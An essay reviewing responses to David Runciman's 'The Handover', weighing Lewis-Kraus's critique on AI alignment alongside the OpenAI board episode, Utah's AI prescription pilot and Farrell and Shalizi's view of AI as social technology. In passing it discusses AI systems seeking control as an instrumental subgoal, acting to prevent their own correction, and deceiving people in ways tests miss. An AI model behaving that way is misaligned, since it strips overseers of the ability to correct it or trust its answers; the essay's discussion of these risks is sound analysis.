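The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow made the broadest case for other possibilities in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), which Runciman disputes in a long note. *We make our own history, but in circumstances of other people’s choosing* (Rossi, de Dijn and colleagues, 2024), an exchange in which Wengrow took part, summarises the book's main claims. The book argues that complex societies need not be hierarchical, that history doesn't move through a fixed sequence of stages, and that there was no irreversible transition to anything like a state. It also argues that for much of their past, people experimented freely with different ways of living together.

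This doesn't necessarily contradict Runciman's introduction. He says that pre-modern life was "stifled" because models of collective existence were so hard to move from one place to another. Graeber and Wengrow say that there were a great many models, but few of them may have travelled. Runciman's First Singularity also begins in the seventeenth century, long after most of the societies that interest Graeber and Wengrow. Their history does weaken any argument that, because states dominate today, large numbers of people can't live together without them.

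The historian Walter Scheidel partly supports Runciman in *Resetting History's Dial?* (2022). He praises Graeber and Wengrow for their global reach and for doubting the link between state power and civilisation, but he thinks they rely too heavily on ideas to explain the broad course of history. If people were free to choose among so many arrangements, why did so many of them end up living under states? Runciman's answer, which is at least a partial one, is that the modern form of the state is easy to copy. But a form of government can also spread because it is good at winning wars, and its success would be poor evidence that people could not build a better one.

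## Does the book underplay the dangers peculiar to AI?

Most of the objections so far concern Runciman's account of states and corporations. In *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines* (*New Yorker*, December 2023), Gideon Lewis-Kraus largely accepts that account but doubts that it prepares anyone for an AI system that escapes human control. He is more sympathetic to the book than Eagleton or Donoghue, but he finds a more serious gap in it.

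### Precedents and reassurance

Lewis-Kraus begins with the ways people calm themselves about a new technology. One is to find a precedent. His example is Daniel Immerwahr's article on deepfakes, the realistic fake images and videos that AI can produce. Immerwahr pointed out that faked photographs spread along with photography, and that viewers mostly learned to judge pictures in context. Another is to compare the machine's faults with our own. People make things up, as ChatGPT does, and eyewitnesses as well as facial recognition systems pick out the wrong suspect.

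He is warier of the second argument because it can become an excuse for giving machines authority they haven't earned. He describes a loop in aviation in which mediocre pilots crash planes, automation makes up for their mistakes, and even worse pilots can then fly. When the automation fails, those pilots don't know how to recover.

Both arguments depend on change being gradual enough for people to handle new problems roughly as they handled old ones. Lewis-Kraus thinks this assumption is reasonable and may well be true. But it rules out from the start a real break in history, which is what the people most frightened of AI are predicting.

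### The sociopath and the state

The break he has in mind comes from the *alignment problem*, the difficulty of making a powerful AI system pursue what people actually want. A system can do harm without being hostile. In Lewis-Kraus's example, a cleaning robot asked to reduce untidiness kills the dog. The *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals, gives a reason to doubt that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that this was wrong. Lewis-Kraus cites the existence of murderous sociopaths as evidence. People have managed to contain them so far, but a superintelligent one might command resources that no human killer ever had.

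The thesis removes a reason for comfort, but it doesn't imply that intelligent machines will have bad goals or indicate how likely a disaster is. Lewis-Kraus himself allows that the threat might seem "wildly implausible or remote".

His claim that history offers no parallel is less secure, because Runciman finds one in states, which he calls "persons without scruples". A state can order people to kill in wartime and excuse them from ordinary morality, and it has far greater resources than any murderer. On this account, people have lived for centuries with something very powerful that has no conscience.

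People have lived with powerful states for four centuries, but no state has been cleverer than the people living under it. Runciman himself denies that Hobbes's state has any intelligence of its own. People can hope to outwit something that is strong but no cleverer than they are, so their experience with states would be of doubtful use against a superintelligence.

### Runciman turns the comparison round

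Lewis-Kraus writes that *The Handover* at first seems likely to offer the usual reassurance, but Runciman instead uses fears about AI to explain what is already wrong with states and corporations, which have drives of their own that don't match what people or the planet need. In a passage Lewis-Kraus quotes, Runciman links states to the fear of machines we can't switch off, because we depend on them too much or can't find the switch, and corporations to the fear of machines that copy themselves until nobody can regulate them.

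People who study AI safety also worry about *instrumental subgoals*, the intermediate aims a machine might adopt to reach its final one. Gaining control is the most likely subgoal, because control helps with almost any task. In Lewis-Kraus's paraphrase, Runciman thinks anyone who finds this preposterous hasn't been paying attention to governments and companies.

Runciman does describe a way of living with these machines. Governments go wrong by becoming exploitative and corrupt, and companies by making their own rules. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call the space between these failures a "narrow corridor", where state and company hold each other in check and citizens have both freedom and security. But as Lewis-Kraus reads the book, the state has become more remote from ordinary people and power has shifted towards companies. The precedent is still going badly, so it offers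 little comfort about AI.

Runciman thinks "artificial persons gone wrong" are a larger risk than rogue individuals or rogue technology, and he expects AI to make them more dangerous, for example through automated weapons and mass surveillance. Lewis-Kraus concludes that we could face several overlapping alignment problems before anyone builds a superintelligence.

The book is hardly complacent, and it covers the danger that Lewis-Kraus thinks is new. In the introduction Runciman says that AI systems are starting to write their own code, which will make them "a lot smarter than us", perhaps very quickly. Smith took from the book a warning that AI may become self-directing and that people must restrain it while they still can. But Lewis-Kraus calls the concluding chapter on such scenarios "perfunctory" and says they don't seem to rank high among Runciman's priorities.

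### Can anyone appeal to the machine?

Lewis-Kraus wants more on AI mainly because states are supposed to get their legitimacy from the popular will, and the people who run them can at least in theory be persuaded, whereas an unaligned AI wouldn't care about people. Donoghue had also stressed that organisations consist of people, but Lewis-Kraus uses the point to ask what anyone could do once the machine had gone wrong. He adds that corporations pursued more than profit before shareholders gained so much power over them, and that Lea Ypi had reminded Runciman of other possible forms of collective life.

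He admits that appeals to the state have seldom worked. His best evidence that they can work is a set of Cold War stories about military subordinates who refused to start a nuclear exchange. Lewis-Kraus wonders whether those men would have held out against a state acting on a machine's advice.

Runciman has an even darker view of the same problem. He told Lewis that nuclear powers gain an advantage by showing that they have fewer humans in the process, which gives them a motive to get rid of these people. The difference between states and AI that Lewis-Kraus relies on is real, but governments can give it up, and they can do so using AI systems that follow orders perfectly.

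The two dangers still differ in how easily people could undo them. A government that has automated its missile launches can put officers back in charge of them, but people may lose that option if an AI system acts to prevent its own correction. States also resist people who try to switch them off, though they do it through police and soldiers, who sometimes change sides.

### Runciman's case, and the OpenAI board

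Runciman thinks that members of the AI-safety community "overestimate the worth of human intelligence" and so miss how far people have already compromised their own decision-making. His conversation with Lewis before the essay came out helps to explain this view. He told her that a person with a brilliant idea and no organisation "will not take over anything but your shed". Jeff Bezos's idea of selling books by post, he said, was about a hundred years old, and his genius was for building a company. Runciman made a similar point about nuclear war. If a president presses the red button, the catastrophe happens because of the machinery that makes the button work, so voters should change that machinery as well as avoid electing a reckless president.

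This is convincing for nuclear weapons but less so for AI. The man in the shed has to persuade other people to work for him, whereas software can be copied, so an AI system might supply its own workforce. Runciman's picture of corporations as machines that replicate themselves ought to have made him more worried about this.

His claim to Lewis that any such catastrophe would come from losing control of "political and economic machines" has a related weakness. A company with a conscientious board and a competent regulator could still build an unaligned system by mistake if nobody has a reliable method for giving it the right goals. Better institutions might slow the company down, which could matter a great deal, but they wouldn't provide that method.

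Solving the technical problem might not be enough either. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who once led a team at Anthropic, told Robert Wiblin in August 2025 that humans could lose control of the future even if AI systems faithfully followed their operators' goals. His personal estimate was a 70–80 per cent chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. His argument is close to Runciman's and comes from inside AI safety, so Runciman's criticism of that community doesn't apply to all of it.

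Two days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Runciman cited the dismissal to show Lewis that a company's structure can overrule even its most celebrated member. He called OpenAI a "slightly weird robotic organization" and compared Altman's dismissal to being fired by ChatGPT.

Within days, the example counted against him. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, resigned in solidarity, and more than 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to follow if the board didn't bring Altman back, according to the University of Edinburgh's *OpenAI corporate chaos reveals the war between AI ‘doomers’ and ‘boomers’*. Hendrix (2023) recalls in *The Saga at OpenAI* that it looked at one point as though nearly all of them might join Microsoft and work under Altman there. A majority of the board did have the power to remove Altman, but the threat of a walkout led OpenAI to rehire him.

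This helps Lewis-Kraus's argument, because people inside an organisation reversed its decision, which nobody could do from inside an unaligned AI. But the example offers little comfort, because the staff defeated the board. Lewis had described the board's job as guarding the integrity of the product and, though this went largely unspoken, making sure it didn't kill everyone. The possibility of moving to a much larger corporation gave the staff more leverage.

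Runciman could therefore give up his point about boards and keep the one about losing control of economic machines. Even then he would need some caution, because it is unclear whether safety had anything to do with Altman's dismissal. The board said only that he had not been "consistently candid".

Runciman doesn't seem to have answered Lewis-Kraus. He discussed the book with the philosopher Shannon Vallor at the Edinburgh Futures Institute and with Adam McCauley, an adviser at Canada's Department of National Defence, but the organisers' descriptions of both conversations give only the book's thesis. The Hay Festival announcement of his 2024 talk also gives only the thesis, still calling states and corporations "immensely powerful robots". No later statement by him on AI has come to light, so it is hard to say whether the progress of 2025 and 2026 has changed his mind.

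### From answers to decisions in Utah

One of Runciman's few prescriptions is to remember the difference between machines that give answers and machines that make decisions. Lewis-Kraus objects that the distinction is blurry and that it is a short step from giving answers to making decisions. Runciman's own wording supports the first point. In a passage Lewis-Kraus quotes, Runciman calls the state a "decision-making mechanism" and then says that "it will simply give you an answer".

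Utah has since provided a good test of the second part. In December 2025 the state began letting an AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 190 common drugs. A human doctor had to issue the first prescription, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce's summary, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, specifies that the AI "will not issue new prescriptions".

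Ten months later Utah approved an AI from a different company, Nolla Health, to do that for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review). *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes how the doctor's role shrinks over three stages. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations in real cases, so a doctor would disagree with fewer than four in a hundred. The last column of the table applies that rate to each stage, assuming one prescription per patient.

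| Stage | Patients | What the doctor does | Prescriptions a doctor would dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Approves each one before the patient gets it | Up to 4, all stopped in time |
| 2 | 500 | Reviews them daily, after the AI has issued them | Up to 20, all found afterwards |
| 3 | No figure given | Reviews a sample each week | Found only if they fall in the sample |

A disputed prescription isn't necessarily harmful, and doctors disagree with each other too. But the table shows where the machine crosses Runciman's line between giving an answer and making a decision. In the first stage the doctor can reject the machine's answer, while in the second the machine makes the decision. The software doesn't have to change between the stages, because they differ only in when the doctor looks at the prescription.

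The arrangement also suggests why a machine could easily go from giving answers to making decisions. While it only gives answers, it builds up a record, and a good record is the obvious argument for letting it decide. If a doctor agrees with it 96 times in 100, paying the doctor to check its answers will seem unnecessary.

According to Drug Topics (2026), Doctronic plans to let its AI make prescription renewal decisions independently in later phases, while still listing the company's physician as the prescriber. Doctronic has accepted liability for any problems, but patients may not be able to tell from the prescription that the doctor named on it didn't make the decision.

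None of this makes the pilot reckless. It covers only adults without severe acne, the system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and the trial ends on 5 October 2027. The law professor Sara Gerke has asked whether it also needs federal permission, and such questions are a normal part of a working legal system. Runciman could add that a state office and a company moved the line, by stages and in public, and that the AI played no part in the decision. His distinction identifies very well what changed in Utah, but not when such a change is acceptable. A strict rule that machines may only give answers would deny people quick treatment for mild acne without much reason.

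### Machines that mislead

Limiting machines to giving answers protects people only if the answers are honest. If a system chooses its answers to bring about a particular decision, the person who formally decides has little real control. Lewis-Kraus says there is evidence that AI systems have already learned to deceive, though he doesn't elaborate.

Researchers can test a system for deception, but they look for failures they already know how to recognise. Lewis-Kraus also worries about a capable system whose deception nobody has noticed, and a good result on a known test can't rule that out.

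The stakes depend on whether the person receiving the answer can check it. A dermatologist can look at the patient's face, while an officer with a few minutes to respond to a missile warning can check very little.

### AI as another bureaucracy

In *AI as Social Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi make an argument that resembles Runciman's, though they don't mention him. They say that the Singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution, an idea Shalizi put forward in a 2010 blog post, and they treat AI as a further stage of that upheaval, comparable to markets and bureaucracies.

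Farrell and Shalizi argue that these systems all simplify. No government can deal with millions of people in full detail, so it works with categories and statistics, which Farrell and Shalizi call *coarse-grainings*. Sahay (2026), in *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*, compares such a representation to a "lossy JPG", a compressed image that has lost some of its detail. A large language model is also a coarse-graining, of an enormous body of text.

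Farrell and Shalizi disagree with Runciman about agency. They think that neither the older institutions nor current AI has anything that deserves to be called intention, and that it is a mistake to see large models as developing into self-motivated agents. If they are right, Runciman's artificial agents and Lewis-Kraus's indifferent superintelligence are both the wrong starting points. But a system without intentions can still be dangerous, as when the cleaning robot kills the dog without intending any harm.

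They are more persuasive about what happens when governments adopt AI. They quote Dean Ball, who soon afterwards became the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Ball predicted that when a chief executive says "jump", up to millions of AI agents will ask how high. He connected this with the theory that a president should have absolute command of the executive branch, and a government like that would have nobody left inside it to refuse an order.

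Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI could replace officials. As well as carrying out instructions, officials weigh goals that have no common measure, such as the needs of a war and the needs of civilians, and no algorithm can settle such a choice objectively. But people can do damage by believing that AI will replace officials. One of the two asked somebody close to Elon Musk's DOGE, which was cutting the federal workforce, whether firing so many experts would harm national security, and was told that it didn't matter because human-level AI would arrive in 2026.

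Farrell and Shalizi also warn that statistical models do well on common cases at the expense of rare ones, and may give no sign that a case is unusual. This danger doesn't require superintelligence or deception. A human official can reconsider the rule when a case is strange, but an algorithm applies the pattern it has learned. This matters for the last stage of the Utah pilot, because a weekly sample is good at finding common mistakes but can easily miss rare ones.

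It also weakens Lewis-Kraus's assurance that people can appeal to the state. Farrell and Shalizi describe how grain merchants in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted wheat into broad grades. The owners of the grain elevators mixed good wheat with worse until the blend just qualified for a higher grade, and kept the profit. Farmers felt they were being robbed but struggled to explain how, because the grading system looked like a technical matter. Citizens whose cases go through an AI system may likewise be unable to tell the officials in charge what went wrong, even if those officials are human and willing to listen.
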